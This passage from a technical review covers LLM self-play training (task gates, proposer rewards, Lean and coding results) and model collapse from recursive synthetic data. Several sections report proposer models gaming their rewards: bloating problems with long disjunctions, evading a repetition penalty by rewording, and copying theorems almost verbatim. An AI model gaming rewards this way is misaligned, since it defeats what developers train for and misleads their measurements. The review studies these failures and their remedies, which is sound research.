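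They conclude that a strict gate is enough to keep training stable, and that none of the rewards they tested can do so alone. However, their runs lasted at most 700 steps. In He and colleagues' experiments, the most stable form of majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps, so the gate may only delay the failure of intrinsic rewards. They also defined the proposer's reward so that it was highest for tasks the solver never got right. A reward that excludes such tasks, as Absolute Zero's does, might have done better without the gate.

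### A gate that leaks

In practice, a filter lets some bad tasks through. To test how many can get through before training fails, Pu and colleagues admitted a fixed share of the tasks that failed the check, with both rewards intrinsic. Admitting 5% of them raised the gap during training from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new programs fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Accuracy was still 65.1% when 20% were admitted, but it dropped to 0.4% when 40% were.

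The sudden drop probably comes from feedback, in which training on invalid tasks leads the proposer to write more of them. Suppose that 60 of the proposer's 100 tasks are valid and the gate admits 40% of the invalid ones. The pool then holds 76 tasks, of which 16, or 21%, are invalid. If the proposer writes only 20 valid tasks in the next hundred after training on this pool, the same gate admits 32 invalid ones, which make up 62% of the new pool.

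A developer could easily miss the collapse. At the 40% leak, the average over a broader set of tests was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, because that set included easier and less closely related questions. The gap during training was a much earlier warning, but measuring it requires the real outputs.

The researchers also tried a strict gate for the first 150 steps, followed by a 5% leak. By step 500, accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for a run that kept the strict gate. The same leak had done almost no harm when it was there from the start, so some of this difference may be chance.

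Even with the strict gate, the solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the tasks already in the pool. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were entering it. Letting in more bad tasks didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

### Needlessly complicated tasks

A task can be valid and suitably difficult but still useless. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening in mathematics. The goal was to solve as many as possible of 3,323 problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For each unsolved problem, the proposer wrote a related but easier one for the solver to practise on.

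When the proposer's reward depended only on difficulty, it learned to write long conclusions of the form "A or B or C". These became much more common after about 4 million attempts at writing problems and proofs, and eventually appeared in more than 80% of its problems, compared with under 10% of the originals. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the original length. These problems gave the solver more practice but didn't help it solve the targets.

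The remedy was a third role, the Guide, which scores each new problem for its relevance to the target and for its clarity:

proposer's reward = (1 − s) · Guide's score

The first factor is zero if the solver never solves the problem or the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise, a problem with a success rate of 25% and a Guide score of 0.5 earns 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. With the Guide, the problems stayed close to the originals in length and form.

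The Guide is a frozen copy of the starting model, but the researchers rewrote its instructions to penalise flaws they found when reading problems from a long trial run. They also fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini so that it would use the right format.

Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the training runs and estimated that the full method would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. These estimates can vary by about 1.1 points, so the Guide's advantage is modest. The gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was larger, about 7%. Self-play also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary training never solved.

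After 6.3 million generations, the model with 7 billion parameters had solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion. But the larger model had only four attempts at each problem, while the smaller one had trained on the same problems for about 200 rounds. The result shows that long training can make up for size on a fixed set of problems, but it doesn't show that the smaller model had become better at mathematics than the larger one.

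Other versions of the experiment show what the proposer contributes. A proposer that didn't see the unsolved problems wrote many difficult ones, but the solver did no better than with ordinary training. A frozen proposer helped until the solver had mastered the kinds of problem the proposer could write. With one training method, the solver failed first. Its answers became so uniform that it solved each problem either every time or never, which left the proposer with no reward to learn from.

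### Repeated and copied tasks

R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares the wording of questions within one batch. Li and colleagues found that its proposer could avoid the penalty and still repeat itself, either by returning to questions from earlier rounds or by changing the story and keeping the calculation. For example, a question about chickens and rabbits may require exactly the same steps as one about cars and wheels.

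The R-Diverse method stores the questions from all earlier rounds. Another model turns each question into a short program with neutral variable names, and the proposer loses reward if this program is too similar to earlier ones. The table compares several methods that start from Qwen3-4B-Base. MMLU-Pro is a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

| Training | Average of seven maths tests | MMLU-Pro |
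|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 37.4% |
| Absolute Zero | 46.4% | 52.6% |
| SPIRAL | 47.0% | 53.2% |
| R-Zero | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| R-Diverse, three rounds | 50.7% | 54.9% |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | 52.6% | 55.2% |

R-Diverse was still improving in its fifth round, whereas R-Zero typically levelled off or declined after the third. All the methods gained 14 to 18 points on MMLU-Pro, although one trained on code, another on games and the others on maths. Much of that gain probably comes from something they share, such as learning to give answers in the expected form.

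*CompassPlay* gives another reason to question how much the proposer learns. It trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in three ways on coding tasks the model made itself. One way used only the solver's reward, so the model got no training in proposing tasks.

| Training | Three coding tests | Five maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Solver's reward only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Absolute Zero | 56.9% | 47.7% |
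| CompassPlay | 58.4% | 50.4% |

When the proposer received no reward, the model made most of Absolute Zero's gains on coding and all of its gains on maths. This result comes from a single run, while the figures for the other two methods are averages of three runs.

*CompassPlay* rewards a task if training on it would move the solver's weights in much the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. In the coding experiment, the reference set was 32 maths problems with correct solutions, which the proposer never saw. The outside information in those solutions may explain part of the advantage in maths.

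In a second experiment, with theorems in Lean, the proposer did see the reference. It received a theorem that the solver had already proved and had to write a new one, and its reward depended on how the new proof compared with the old. The easiest way to earn a high reward was to copy the theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible tasks were near-copies, many of which differed only in variable names.

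Multiplying the reward by one minus the overlap in wording cut the share of copies to below 0.5%. The solver then proved as many theorems in 93 rounds as it did in 150 with a plain reward for difficulty, using 40% less computing time. After 150 rounds, it had proved 2,031 theorems, only slightly more than the 2,010 with the plain reward. Rewarding novelty alone gave worse results than rewarding difficulty, because a new task isn't necessarily useful.

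### Agents that design their own exercises

It is harder for a proposer to determine whether a task is possible when the task takes many steps. For example, if an agent has to use several apps to settle a shared bill, a description of the apps isn't enough to establish whether it can be done.

In Explorer-Zero, the proposer explores the environment, announces a task and carries it out. The system saves the final state, which defines success, and any intermediate states that the proposer marks as subtasks. A solver that fails the whole task still gets credit for the subtasks it completed, so failed attempts can receive different rewards. Liu and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps.

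| Training | AppWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
| Self-play, tasks written without exploring | 29.5% |
| Self-play, tasks that the proposer completed first | 45.8% |
| The same, with credit for subtasks | 59.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks | 62.7% |
| Self-play, then human-written tasks | 69.2% |

Self-play worked nearly as well as training on human-written tasks, and combining the two worked best. People still built the simulation, which determined what each action did.

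The proposer can also write the simulation itself. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes complete environments as programs, each with a hint, and then learns to act in them. Its reward as designer is the difference between its score with the hint and its score without it. The reward is therefore zero for impossible tasks, where the hint doesn't help, and for tasks so easy that no hint is needed. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way scored an average of 5.3 points higher across eight tests than one trained with the best method that used fixed environments. The researchers found it critical to give the designer documents from a large pretraining corpus, because a model working only from its own knowledge cannot set tasks that go beyond that knowledge.

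### Practising for one hard problem

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) trains a model for a single programming problem, which it must solve without feedback on its answers. The proposer reads this target problem and writes easier, related ones. For example, if the target involves finding the largest common divisor of various groups of numbers, a practice problem might be to find the largest number that divides at least K items in a list.

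For each practice problem, the proposer first writes a program that solves it, then writes a description and test inputs to match the program. Running the program gives the expected outputs. The Python interpreter is therefore the only outside check on the practice problems, and it doesn't check the target. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time.

On difficult problems from LiveCodeBench, this raised the share of correct submissions from Qwen3-8B by 35 percentage points. The gains depended on the model's existing ability, and practice made almost no difference on problems that it had solved in no more than 10% of its attempts. Majority voting did slightly better than self-play when the model's most common answer was already right, but self-play did better when a wrong answer was more common than the right one.

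The method therefore mainly makes the model more reliable at problems it can already solve some of the time. Yoshiyama and colleagues suggest that problems it cannot solve at all will probably require outside information or a much stronger search.

### Pretraining without data

All these systems start from a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts both models from random weights. One model, the generator, writes programs in a minimal programming language with eight basic instructions. Running a program produces a string of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The other model, the learner, trains to predict each byte from the ones before it.

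The generator gets a higher reward if training on its output would change the learner's weights along the same line as their overall change during the second half of training so far. Patterns that the learner has mastered produce almost no change, and random noise produces changes in unrelated directions, so both get little reward. Rewarding difficulty would fail because a program can make its output arbitrarily hard to predict by adding random bytes.

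The learner never trained on natural data, but its predictions of text, images, music and speech improved steadily as the researchers used more computing power. The improvement was much slower when they drew programs at random from the same language. The generator found a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, while random sampling would take more than 53,000 rounds on average. The learner could also learn simple tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples in its context with almost 100% accuracy.

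Cowsik and colleagues distinguish general patterns, such as repetition and nesting, from facts about a particular world. Running programs can provide unlimited examples of the patterns, but training on them would never teach a model who was president in 2006. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers used natural text and DNA to choose the training settings. Artificial data from hand-designed grammars worked better than self-play for predicting text and code.

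### Tasks that no program can check

Self-play has produced the clearest gains where a program can check the answers, or where people have supplied documents, reference solutions or a simulated world. R-Zero and R-Diverse do not use a checker, but their rewards come from majority votes, which can reinforce the model's mistakes.

In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) survey existing research and find that it concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. They argue that the field needs to move beyond such tasks. They also report results from self-training in which a model repeatedly learned from answers it had selected itself. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 45.3% to 50.6% in three rounds, and a smaller version from 37.1% to 40.3%. Further rounds brought little improvement or made the models worse.

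Their own small experiments looked at what a proposer would need to set open-ended tasks. They had models write 1,000 requests and measured the effective number of distinct kinds. With no examples, GPT-5.5 scored 11.1 and DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0. Prompts that drew on a whole collection of 175 example tasks raised the score to 29.1, higher than the collection's own score of 20.0. Even a strong proposer therefore seems to cover only a narrow range unless someone gives it varied material.

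Open-ended tasks also need a judge. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 pairs of answers in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead the judge. The models chose the better answer in 36–54% of cases (guessing would give 50%). With written criteria for each task, they chose it in 64–84%. In a self-play loop, even the best of these judges would have rewarded the worse answer in about one in six of these pairs.

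## Loss of variety over generations of model-written data

A proposer that covers a narrow range of tasks limits its student. If that student then writes the training data for the next model, and so on, the range can shrink with every generation. Researchers call this model collapse. Imperfect copying is enough to cause it, even without a biased teacher, as in the transfer of hidden traits, or a reward for agreement.

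### How copying loses information

Suppose a word makes up 1% of a text. The chance that a random sample of 100 words doesn't contain it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the word is missing, a model that exactly matched the sample's frequencies would give it a probability of zero. That model would never write the word, and neither would any model trained only on its output. Real language models rarely give a token a probability of exactly zero, but they can make it very unlikely.

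The word may also appear two or three times in the sample and become more common. Its average frequency over many chains stays at 1%, but a chain that has lost the word cannot get it back. Eventually only one word remains in each chain. A word's chance of being the one that remains equals its original frequency, so this word has a 99% chance of disappearing.

The same thing happens when a model fits a bell curve to 100 numbers, draws 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, and repeats. The variance measures how widely the numbers spread around their average. A sample's numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the average of the curve they came from, so each fitted curve has, on average, 99% of the previous variance. After 100 generations, about 37% is left. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance corrects for this. The average over many runs of this process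 then stays at 100%, but only because the variance grows a lot in a few of them. In a typical run it still falls to about 36%.

Larger samples slow this loss. With a million numbers per generation, the average variance would take about a million generations to fall to 37% of its original value. But a word that occurs on average once in a million words is still missing from 37% of million-word samples, so a larger dataset mainly changes which words are at risk of disappearing.

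### The original experiments

The term "model collapse" comes from a 2023 preprint by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, and became widely known when *Nature* published a later version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). For the *Nature* paper, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation of every 64-token passage in its training text, producing an artificial dataset of the same size. The next generation trained on that dataset and wrote another.

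They measured performance on real articles by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, for which lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text had lowered it from 115 to 34. Without any real text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, perplexity rose only slightly, although these models also trained for ten passes instead of five.

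The researchers distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. The ninth-generation model continued an opening about medieval church towers with text about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Variety shrank as later generations produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, and errors accumulated as they also produced some text that the original model would almost never have generated.

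The models generated text with beam search, which probably made this worse because it looks for the most probable continuation and so tends to leave out rare wording. Xie and Hu warn that other cautious settings, such as a low sampling temperature, also remove rare content from the next generation's training data.

### Replacing the data or adding to it

In the main experiment, each generation's text replaced the text before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, 2024) tested keeping the old data and adding the new. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each new model started from random weights. The loss on the original stories rose with every generation when new data replaced old, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. Training the replacement models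 on purely synthetic datasets as large as the accumulated ones slowed this rise but did not stop it.

The researchers also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation adds a batch of the same size, the errors relative to the first model are roughly as follows:

| Generation | New batch replaces old | Growing dataset, all from the latest model | Original and all later batches kept |
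|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

If each new batch of data replaces the old, every generation adds the same amount of error. If the batches accumulate, the tenth is only a tenth of the data, so its noise shifts the model a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much squared error. The total is then the first generation's squared error times 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

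Although real data makes up only 1% of the collection by the hundredth generation, the error is still bounded. But the synthetic batches have used considerable resources and made the model slightly worse, whereas a hundred batches of real data would have cut the error to about a hundredth of its starting value. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulating synthetic data gives a worse final model than training on real data alone.

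The experiments leave some doubt about whether accumulation preserves rare content. In a test on pictures of faces, it preserved broad differences between faces but seemed to lose details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" children's stories, so those stories may have had less variety to lose than human writing.

### Harm from a small synthetic share

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion, also using linear regression. Their model trains once on a mixture of real and synthetic data. When there are many examples for each input variable, its error is approximately

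error = σ² · d/n + p² · c²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, d is the number of input variables, n is the number of examples and p is the share of examples that are synthetic. The quantity c² measures how much the rule behind the synthetic data differs from the true one. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error stops falling unless the synthetic share also shrinks towards zero.

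The researchers warn that even a 1% synthetic share can have this effect, but the effect may be small under the formula. If σ² and c² are both 1, the error can't fall below 0.01 with a 10% share, or below 0.0001 with a 1% share. At 1%, a developer would need about 10,000 examples per variable before the synthetic data accounted for half the error.

This is consistent with the result on accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied whether errors grow without limit over many generations, using synthetic data with fresh random noise each time. Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether a larger dataset keeps improving a single model when all the synthetic data shares the same mistake. Accumulation can therefore keep errors from growing without limit even if the synthetic data stops the model from improving. Which assumption about errors is more realistic depends on how much the models writing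 the data have in common.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of stories. Synthetic stories slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers expected the improvement to stop completely, but they did not observe this.

Some of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the accumulation study, argue that the catastrophic predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions, especially that developers delete all earlier data. They still consider the loss of rare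 content a serious threat.

### Links to outside data

New human text can restore lost variety as well as slow its loss. In the earlier example, if ten of the 100 words in each sample came from the original text, a missing word would have about a 10% chance of returning in each generation. Xie and Hu's description of collapse as generally irreversible applies only to a chain cut off from the original data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) says that small fixed proportions of human text appear insufficient, and treats the amount needed as an open question.

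Developers often train on text from several models, which may have learned from one another. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent such a system as a network with arrows from teachers to students. Real data and fixed models count as stable sources. They prove, for linear regression and a broader class of statistical models, that collapse depends on whether a model learns from others that have no path back to a stable source.

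In one of their examples, one model trains only on its own output, and a second learns from both that model and a stable source. Both collapse, the second because it keeps learning from the first one's growing errors. A stable teacher therefore doesn't make up for another that no longer receives outside data. Ordinary distillation avoids this problem because the teacher stays fixed.

### Changes in grammar and style

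Average error is a poor measure of which parts of language disappear. Liu's *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It* (May 2026) tracked 17 features of English through ten rounds of self-training in five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In each round, a model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained on them, with no human text added.

In GPT-2's output, connecting words such as "however" and "moreover" became 126% more frequent, hedges such as "perhaps" 44%, and em-dashes 29%. Question marks fell by 92%, parentheses by 57% and the passive voice by 56%. Common measures of complexity still rose, including average word length, which increased by 25%, so a developer who tracked only those measures might have thought the writing was getting richer.

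Liu proposes that features decline faster if they require more nested grammatical relations. An em-dash has a depth of 0, most questions and passives have a depth of 2, and the subjunctive, as in "if I were", has a depth of 3. The table shows the average change in frequency at each depth for four of the models.

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | +25% | −10% | −47% | −53% |
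| Pythia 410M | +252% | +79% | +25% | −71% |
| Pythia 1.4B | +200% | +50% | +131% | −44% |
| Pythia 2.8B | +345% | +51% | −3% | +4% |

Surface markers clearly increased in every model, but the loss of deep grammar is not clear in all of them. In the largest model, the deeper features barely changed on average. Parentheses increased by 723% in Pythia 1.4B and account for most of that model's increase at depth 2. The subjunctive is the only feature at depth 3.

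Across all five models, a feature's depth correlated with its rate of decline at 0.54, compared with 0.23 for its starting frequency. When GPT-2 trained on fresh human text instead, the correlation with depth was close to zero, so further training alone doesn't explain the pattern. But all the prompts were statements, which probably exaggerated the loss of questions. The assigned depths are also debatable. Liu puts irregular past forms such as "went" at depth 2 and regular ones such as "walked" at depth 1, although both can fill the same place in a sentence. The overall correlation was still significant with the irregular forms moved to depth 1.

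### Each generation amplifies its preferences

Linguists have a different explanation for the decline of irregular verbs, called iterated learning, in which each person or model learns a language from the previous learner's output and then produces examples for the next. Features that are easier to learn survive better, so the language comes to reflect what its learners find easy. If each generation uses an irregular form 5% less often than the previous one did, the form becomes about 40% less frequent after ten generations. A larger sample would not prevent this, because the change comes from a consistent preference and not from chance.

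Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved a strong version of this in 2007. They considered learners that combine the evidence with prior expectations according to the rules of probability, then choose a language in proportion to how likely it seems. Over a long chain of such learners, the languages come to follow those prior expectations, whatever the first learner heard. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016), Chazelle and Wang concluded that such learners eventually learn nothing new from their teachers. They also proved that lengthening the training sessions slightly and steadily can prevent this.

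Researchers have seen weak preferences grow in artificial networks too. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Fausto Carcassi, Shane Steinert-Threlkeld and Jakub Szymanik, with 300 generations of ten small networks each. The networks learned "monotone" quantifiers more easily. "Some" is monotone, because if some dogs run fast, then some dogs run, whereas "an even number of" is not monotone. The quantifiers started with random meanings and developed monotone ones over the generations.

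Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested the theory on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B over ten generations. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages, and the next was a fresh copy of the original model fine-tuned on them. Without a filter, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Uncommon irregular verbs changed first. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, but "went" mostly survived all ten.

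Guo and colleagues' results link loss to rarity more strongly than Liu's do. The two studies counted different features, and Guo and colleagues started from the original model each time, whereas Liu kept training the same one. Rare constructions, such as rhetorical questions, also tend to depend on context, so it is hard to tell whether they are lost because they are rare or because they depend on context.

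### What a checker preserves

Human languages become easier to learn as people pass them on, but the need to be understood keeps them from shrinking to a few words. A language with one word for everything would be easy to learn but useless. Guo and colleagues tried to imitate this need with a filter. A larger model, Llama 2 13B, scored the passages on whether a reader could answer questions about them, whether they contradicted themselves and how well a summary preserved their meaning. The highest-scoring 70% went into training.

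The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B. The first row shows how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar forms, and the second shows accuracy on a test of new combinations of familiar words.

| Measure | Starting text | Ten generations, no filter | Ten generations, quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between meaning and form | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| New combinations | 34% | 21% | 41% |
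| Regular verb forms, English | 62% | 87% | 71% |
| Regular verb forms, German | 48% | 70% | 55% |
| Regular verb forms, Turkish | 71% | 91% | 79% |

Keeping a random 70% of passages gave a match of 0.33, hardly better than no filter, so the improvement came from the scoring. Without scoring, the match first rose to 0.47 and then fell. Guo and colleagues suggest that simplifying the language made it more systematic at first, but it later lost distinctions needed to express meaning.

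The filter preserved useful structure better than variety. Irregular verb forms still declined by 15%, compared with 43% without a filter. The match between meaning and form ended above the 0.43 that the researchers measured in human writing, so the filtered text had become unusually regular. Guo and colleagues cite a similar result from Martin Briesch and colleagues (2023), in which answers stayed correct but became less diverse.

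A filter, like the data gates in self-play, can keep out errors, but it can't restore a rare word that no passage contains. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that models in such chains can stay fluent as they lose facts, so a filter for good style could approve increasingly false text.

When people choose which answers to keep, they add outside judgement, but they can also reduce variety faster than chance does. Suppose two styles of answer are equally common and equally correct, and people keep 80% of the answers in one style and 60% in the other. Each round multiplies the odds of the preferred style by 4/3, so its share rises from 50% to 95% in ten generations. A checker that accepted every correct answer would favour neither style.

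Developers who want to preserve variety therefore need to add material as well as filter it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls continued use of human data the standard remedy and warns that relying on a few synthetic sources makes models more fragile. Liu recommends giving extra weight to human writing with varied sentence structures, such as fiction and legal prose, but not to essays full of connecting words, which models already overproduce.
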